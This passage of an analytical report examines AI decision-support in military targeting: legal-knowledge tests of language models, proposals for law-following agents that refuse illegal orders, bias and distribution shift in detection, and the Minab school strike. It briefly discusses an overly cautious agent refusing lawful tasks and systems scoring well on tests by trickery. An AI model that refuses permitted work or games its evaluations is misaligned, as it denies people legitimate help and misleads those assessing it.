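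All these tests predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which were announced in September 2026. Of these studies, Li and colleagues used the newest models, including GPT-5.4, but they date their tests to January and February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that model's release in March. Newer models can't improve much on the tests of knowledge and refusal, because the scores are already close to the maximum. They may well do better over many turns, but somebody would have to repeat that experiment to find out.

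### Certain facts and borrowed answers

Invented scenarios usually state facts that a real staff would have to establish. The question about 15 deaths supplies the death toll and the value of the target, and Drinkall's menu labels the hospital as a hospital. A system trained on such scenarios practises the last step of a legal assessment and skips the earlier ones, where mistakes like the one at Kunduz begin.

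Li and colleagues tested how models plan with less certain facts by deleting sentences from the scenarios or replacing them with contradictory reports. They scored the plans for tactical quality, so the results don't measure lawfulness directly. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.52 at 60 per cent. When 40 per cent of the information was contradicted, its score was 0.48. The models seldom asked for clarification. When details about terrain and civilians were missing, they often just compared the number of troops on each side, and when two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. The duty to verify targets under Article 57 requires attackers to seek missing information and try to resolve conflicting reports.

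Scenario writers could teach a system to handle uncertain evidence by giving it reports instead of established facts. A scenario might contain an informant's claim from March, a photograph from last week and a phone signal that contradicts both. The correct answer would often be to wait, or to send a drone to gather more information, and it would have to identify the fact in doubt. Such scenarios take much longer to write, and the writers need experience of intelligence work as well as law.

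The model answer also reflects its author's reading of the law. Johns and colleagues take every correct answer from American doctrine, so a model could lose points for giving the ICRC's reading. Even the lawyers' checklists have this weakness. Li and colleagues say the proportionality checklist uses established precedents to compare harm with advantage. International courts have decided very few such cases, so the lawyers must have supplied much of the standard themselves. If developers labelled training data with these checklists, they would get the "illusory precision" that Venkatasubramanian fears.

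### Law-following AI

A small research programme aims to make obedience to the law a design goal for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define a law-following agent as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second requirement matters in a case like the ammunition convoy, where the order was lawful but the use of red crosses was not. The programme covers law in general, and the proceedings summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they agreed.

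O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build legal restraint into AI agents beforehand, and their case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Courts and prosecutors restrain officials only weakly after the event, because of immunity, pardons and the cost of suing a state. An official may still be held back by conscience or by fear of prison or disgrace, but a software agent that simply does what its user wants lacks these restraints. For a military, the proposal means accepting a system that can refuse an officer, and the Pentagon objected to that kind of refusal in its dispute with Anthropic.

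Such an agent must recognise when an action carries an undue risk of breaking the law. One proposal is for it to predict what a court would decide. This may work for tax or traffic law, where courts decide many cases. But so few attacks reach a court that an agent predicting whether a court will convict would approve almost anything. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that judges often leave part of their real reasoning out of their opinions. A military version would do better to predict what independent lawyers would conclude from the information available before the attack.

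Some systems set out a legal argument as a diagram that links each step to a rule or a fact. Researchers have used this technique on American trade secret law and on the ownership of wild animals, and some are trying to combine it with language models. In targeting, a lawyer could use such a diagram to see that the conclusion "military objective" rested on a four-year-old photograph. She would still have to check that the diagram showed how the model reached its answer and wasn't just a plausible defence of it.

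For evaluation, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether the test cases resemble real ones, how subjective the correct answers are, and whether they will stay correct. Developers should also ask whether the test has leaked into the training data and whether a model could score well by some trick. Existing military tests meet these criteria unevenly. Li and colleagues took their scenarios from real wars and discarded those that models seemed to have memorised, though their full check worked only on open models. The questions from American doctrine need revising whenever the Pentagon revises its manual, as it did in 2023.

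Participants doubted that agents should obey every law perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. That argument is weak when applied to the ban on attacking civilians. Vague rules are a harder problem, because a very cautious agent would refuse many lawful attacks and a permissive one would approve unlawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in some situations, but consulting them on every question would remove most of the gain in speed.

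The workshop also considered whether language models can judge what is reasonable. In one recent study, their judgements closely resembled those of human jurors, and both groups gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. If most staffs don't check buildings, a model that applied the reasonable commander standard in the same way might excuse a staff that failed to check one.

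## What has to be checked before such a system is used?

A system is likely to work worst for people who rarely appear in its training data. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the example of people in wheelchairs. A program that learned to count civilians from footage without wheelchair users may overlook them, and if it does, staff will plan an attack as though those people were not there.

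A good average can hide this failure. In an invented test, a program has to detect people in drone footage:

| Group | People in the test | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 9,900 | 198 | 2% |
| In wheelchairs | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 258 | 2.6% |

The program finds 97.4 per cent of all the people in the test, but only 40 per cent of the wheelchair users. Judging it by the average also gives the developer a reason to work on the wheelchair users last, because finding every one of them would prevent only 60 misses, while halving the miss rate for people on foot would prevent 99.

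Testers therefore need to measure the error rate separately for each group, with enough people in each group to do so. If the program misses none of *n* wheelchair users, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 wheelchair users, that is about 10 per cent. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 wheelchair users and no misses.

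### How gaps in the data affect the legal tests

Suppose a radar stands beside a rehabilitation clinic with 20 patients in wheelchairs and ten staff. At the miss rates in the table, the program would report about 18 of the 30 people, and a lawyer would assess proportionality on that figure. If a similar radar stands beside a house where 20 people live, all able to walk, the program would report nearly all 20. Planners trying to choose the target that endangers civilians least, as Article 57 requires, would attack the radar beside the clinic.

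Gaps in the data can also make civilians look like fighters, which undermines distinction. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers writing on the ICRC's blog, give the example of a system whose designers took prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status and forgot that migrant workers use them too. Men with rifles may be hunters or guests at a celebration. A system trained on few examples of local religious gatherings may classify one as a temporary command post. The danger is greatest when the enemy wears no uniform, because the system then has to rely on assumptions about how fighters behave.

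Both errors affect precautions, since attackers must verify their targets and take constant care to spare civilians. Bruun and Bo argue that attackers owe this duty equally to every group in the civilian population. The law also forbids adverse distinction, meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. That ban clearly protects people an army detains, so it applies to detention software, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to targeting.

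Data that includes every group can still mislead if the army watched some groups more closely than others. Suppose two districts of equal size each contain 50 fighters, but the army watches the first four times as closely and identifies 40 fighters there and 10 in the second. A system trained on those identifications will treat living in the first district as a strong sign of being a fighter. Removing each person's district from the data may not help, because their dialect or nearest phone mast can reveal it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a system can reproduce a social bias even after developers have removed the sensitive characteristics.

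### Other places and later dates

Distribution shift, the gap between training and use, is an obvious risk when an army moves a system to a new theatre. Blanchard and Bruun mention a threat detector that learned in the countryside and may be inaccurate in a city. Its alerts can become less reliable even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the program flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and, wrongly, 2 per cent of civilian ones:

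| Per 1,000 vehicles | Rural front | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 200 | 10 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 16 | about 20 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 92% | 31% |

Operators who learned at the front to trust the alerts would find that about two out of three are false in the city.

The error rates usually change as well. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was right less than 30 per cent of the time. The software may well have improved since, but an army that bombs at night in winter still needs the error rate for those conditions. The enemy also adapts. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting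 catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It cites Ukraine's decision in March 2026 to open its battlefield data to its allies' AI models. An ally using this data would get many examples of Russian armour but few examples of how civilians behave in a Gulf port.

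It is better to test the system on a whole province, or the most recent three months, held back from training than on cases drawn at random from the training archive. Random cases come from the same places and months as the training examples, so they will not show how far accuracy falls when the place or period changes. Even the held-back data gives only a rough idea of how the system would do in a new country.

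### What is known about Minab

The old data involved in the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026 was probably not training data. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several more times but did not correct its entry as a naval facility.

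A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In the mission's view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also said they had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Relying on unverified intelligence would be a different error from relying on an outdated entry, though both may have happened. The White House and the State Department reject the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

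Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited a Bloomberg investigation that listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery as contributing factors. Both accounts could be true if the mistake was relying on the software for a check it did not perform. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some staff expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, and that there is no evidence it malfunctioned. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

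*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a harsher account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn that records needed rechecking, but commanders in a hurry set the warnings aside. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven or another program. In neither account did a trained model fail to recognise the school in an image.

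Outdated target data and faulty training data need different fixes. If a database lists a set of coordinates as a naval facility, a system that retrieves the entry will report a naval facility, however good its training was. Fixing outdated target data requires connecting the databases, dating every item, and blocking any target whose latest photograph is older than some limit. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if the system did receive outdated data, somebody had configured it badly, because such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag the age of the data.

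Investigators could test for a training fault by giving the system a current photograph of the school. If the system classified the building as a school, better input might have prevented the strike. If it still classified the building as a naval facility, the training data might have contained too few examples of Iranian schools. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar risk with churches, which is that developers might treat Western architecture as typical of protected buildings everywhere.

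An army can also test the staff and the software together. In an exercise, it could plant 50 outdated entries in the database and count how many anybody catches before an attack is approved. This would show, before the system is used in war, whether the staff are relying on the software for a check it does not perform.

### When a system learns from its own recommendations

Once a system is in use, its recommendations affect the files its successor will learn from. An officer accepts a recommendation, the database stores it as an approved target, and a developer later uses the approval as an example of correct practice. The "virtuous cycle" that JINSA praised in the Israeli system works only if officers judge each recommendation independently.

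Suppose that officers working alone would approve 60 of every 100 doubtful proposals of a certain kind. A system trained on their files gives the next such proposal a score of 0.6 and recommends the attack. Some officers who would have refused now give way. If the share who give way equals the score, then after each retraining

new approval rate = 0.6 + 0.4 × previous approval rate

The approval rate rises from 60 per cent to 84, then to 94 and 97, and keeps approaching 100, even though the buildings and the law have not changed. This looks like progress because each new version agrees with the latest files better than the last one did. If the officers had originally approved only 40 of the 100, the system would recommend refusal, and the same loop would push approvals towards zero.

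Real officers won't defer according to a formula. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that people tend to trust a program's output because they think it is objective, and that if a system keeps learning during use, it may adopt one user's preferences. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states accept less human judgement. A feedback loop, in which officers defer to a system that is learning from them, could lower the standard without anybody deciding to do so.

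The loop can also preserve factual mistakes. If nobody had discovered the error at Minab, the archive would probably record a successful strike on a military facility. According to Zee News, satellite images of the site from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A developer who added those images to the file and used the file as a positive example would teach the next system to associate playgrounds with military targets.

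To measure how recommendations affect officers' judgements, an army could have officers judge a random sample of files before they see any recommendation. If they approve 60 per cent of those and 84 per cent of similar files that come with a recommendation, the 24-point difference is due to the recommendations. Developers should train the next version only on judgements that officers made without one. Every file therefore has to record whether the officer saw a recommendation before judging it.

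### Who should label the test cases?

If the same people label the training data and the test cases, the test cannot reveal the mistakes they share. Suppose annotators label 85 of every 100 people correctly and wrongly mark the other 15, all civil defence workers, as fighters. On a test that uses their labels, a system that copies them perfectly scores 100 per cent, while one that classifies everybody correctly scores 85 per cent. The developer will choose the worse system, and a larger test with labels from the same annotators would make the developer more confident in that choice.

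New annotators help to find a labelling mistake only if they do not share it. A second team will probably share it if they trained with the same manual or start from the first team's labels. For factual questions, the best check is evidence such as a site visit or a hospital's records, rather than another opinion. Even a small sample that investigators have verified this way can reveal an error that 10,000 extra labels from the original team would not.

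A site visit cannot settle whether a legal label is correct, but a second panel of lawyers labelling the same examples can show whether the first was unusually permissive. The second panel should work without seeing the first panel's labels or the system's output. If both panels apply the state's chosen reading of the law and still differ, that is a reason not to treat either panel's answers as the correct ones.

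Someone outside the development team should keep the test cases, because developers who can run the same test many times will adjust the system until it passes, even if they never train on the cases directly. Published benchmarks can't replace such a test, since a system can score well on questions about the law and still miss wheelchair users.

### Does the law require these checks?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A drone that selects and attacks its own targets is clearly a weapon. A decision-support system is harder to classify, because it only makes recommendations and people then attack with a separate weapon.

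On a narrow reading, a program that gives the staff a list of buildings needs no more review than a map does. The broader reading relies on the word "method", which covers the way an army fights. If the program determines which buildings the staff consider, how many civilians they expect to find there and how long they spend on each, the army has changed its way of attacking. Human Rights Watch, in a briefing on decision support, refers to AI-enabled methods of warfare and calls the review one important way to learn how a system will behave. The broader reading is convincing for Lavender or Maven, but much less convincing for a program that translates captured documents.

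A state that prefers the narrow reading must still comply with Article 57. Bruun and Bo argue that correcting bias may be a legal obligation, because the law requires active steps to minimise civilian harm. They accept that nobody can remove every bias, and that states and experts still have to work out exactly what such an obligation would require.

Their argument is strongest for faults that an army knows about. If testers have reported that the program misses 60 per cent of wheelchair users, a commander can't reasonably rely on its count beside a rehabilitation clinic. Without waiting for a new version, he can tell an analyst to watch the entrance or forbid the use of the program near hospitals. If nobody ran the test, the question is whether it was feasible to run. It almost certainly was if the army bought the system two years before the war.

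Armies may reply that they have no time for such checks in battle. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, but argues that a party cannot use time pressure as an excuse if its own choice of software created that pressure. This argument is persuasive for a planned campaign, but less so for a unit under fire, which did not choose the pace.

### What organisations and governments propose

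Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions. One is that systems that contribute to the use of force do not use unreliable or inappropriate data, or data gathered in violation of human rights. Others require meaningful human control and results that people can explain and trace. The moratorium would make armies prove that a system is fit for use before they rely on it. But the word "basis" leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover a program that only highlights vehicles in an image.

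The condition on data can also conflict with the need for coverage. Bruun and Bo note that the more closely a dataset represents a local population, the more information somebody has to collect about those people, which may expand surveillance. A developer can film volunteers in wheelchairs, but an army might have to monitor migrant workers to learn how they use their phones. If the army can't get the data lawfully, it should not use the system to assess those people.

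In 2021 the ICRC recommended narrower bans, on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and on those designed to attack people. It wants limits on the rest, such as on the types of target and the places where armies may use them. These bans wouldn't stop a system like Lavender if an officer formally approves each name. Because of bias, Bruun and Bo propose similar limits on autonomous weapons, confining them to situations such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. For decision-support systems they want several layers of verification.

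Another approach is iterative assessment, in which the army repeats its tests and legal review after every retraining and before every move to a new theatre. Retraining changes the weights, so a review of last year's version may not apply to this year's. Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible iteration but rejects testing systems on real people in battle. But an army can't fully measure distribution shift until the system runs on data from the new theatre. The ICRC specialists Hackett and Comninos suggested a partial answer for detention, which was to run the system on live cases and hide its output from the people who decide. The same trial would work for targeting if commanders were willing to wait several weeks for the results.

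Governments have committed to less. Blanchard and Bruun quote the January 2023 version of the American directive on autonomy in weapons as promising to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", but they give no acceptable error rate from it for any group. The directive's review procedures are for weapon systems, so they largely do not apply to a program that only proposes targets to a staff. A British policy of 2022 names discriminatory results from skewed data as a particular concern. Many states have raised bias in United Nations talks on military AI, but by December 2024 none of the outcome documents reflected this.

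Current American doctrine also does not require a check that might have caught the error at Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that joint targeting doctrine treats the vetting of a target list as an "optional process". In this step, officials look at new imagery and at disagreements over what a site is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to omit vetting for the opening day of a campaign. In October, the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both included provisions requiring the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report, and negotiators were still working on a final text.
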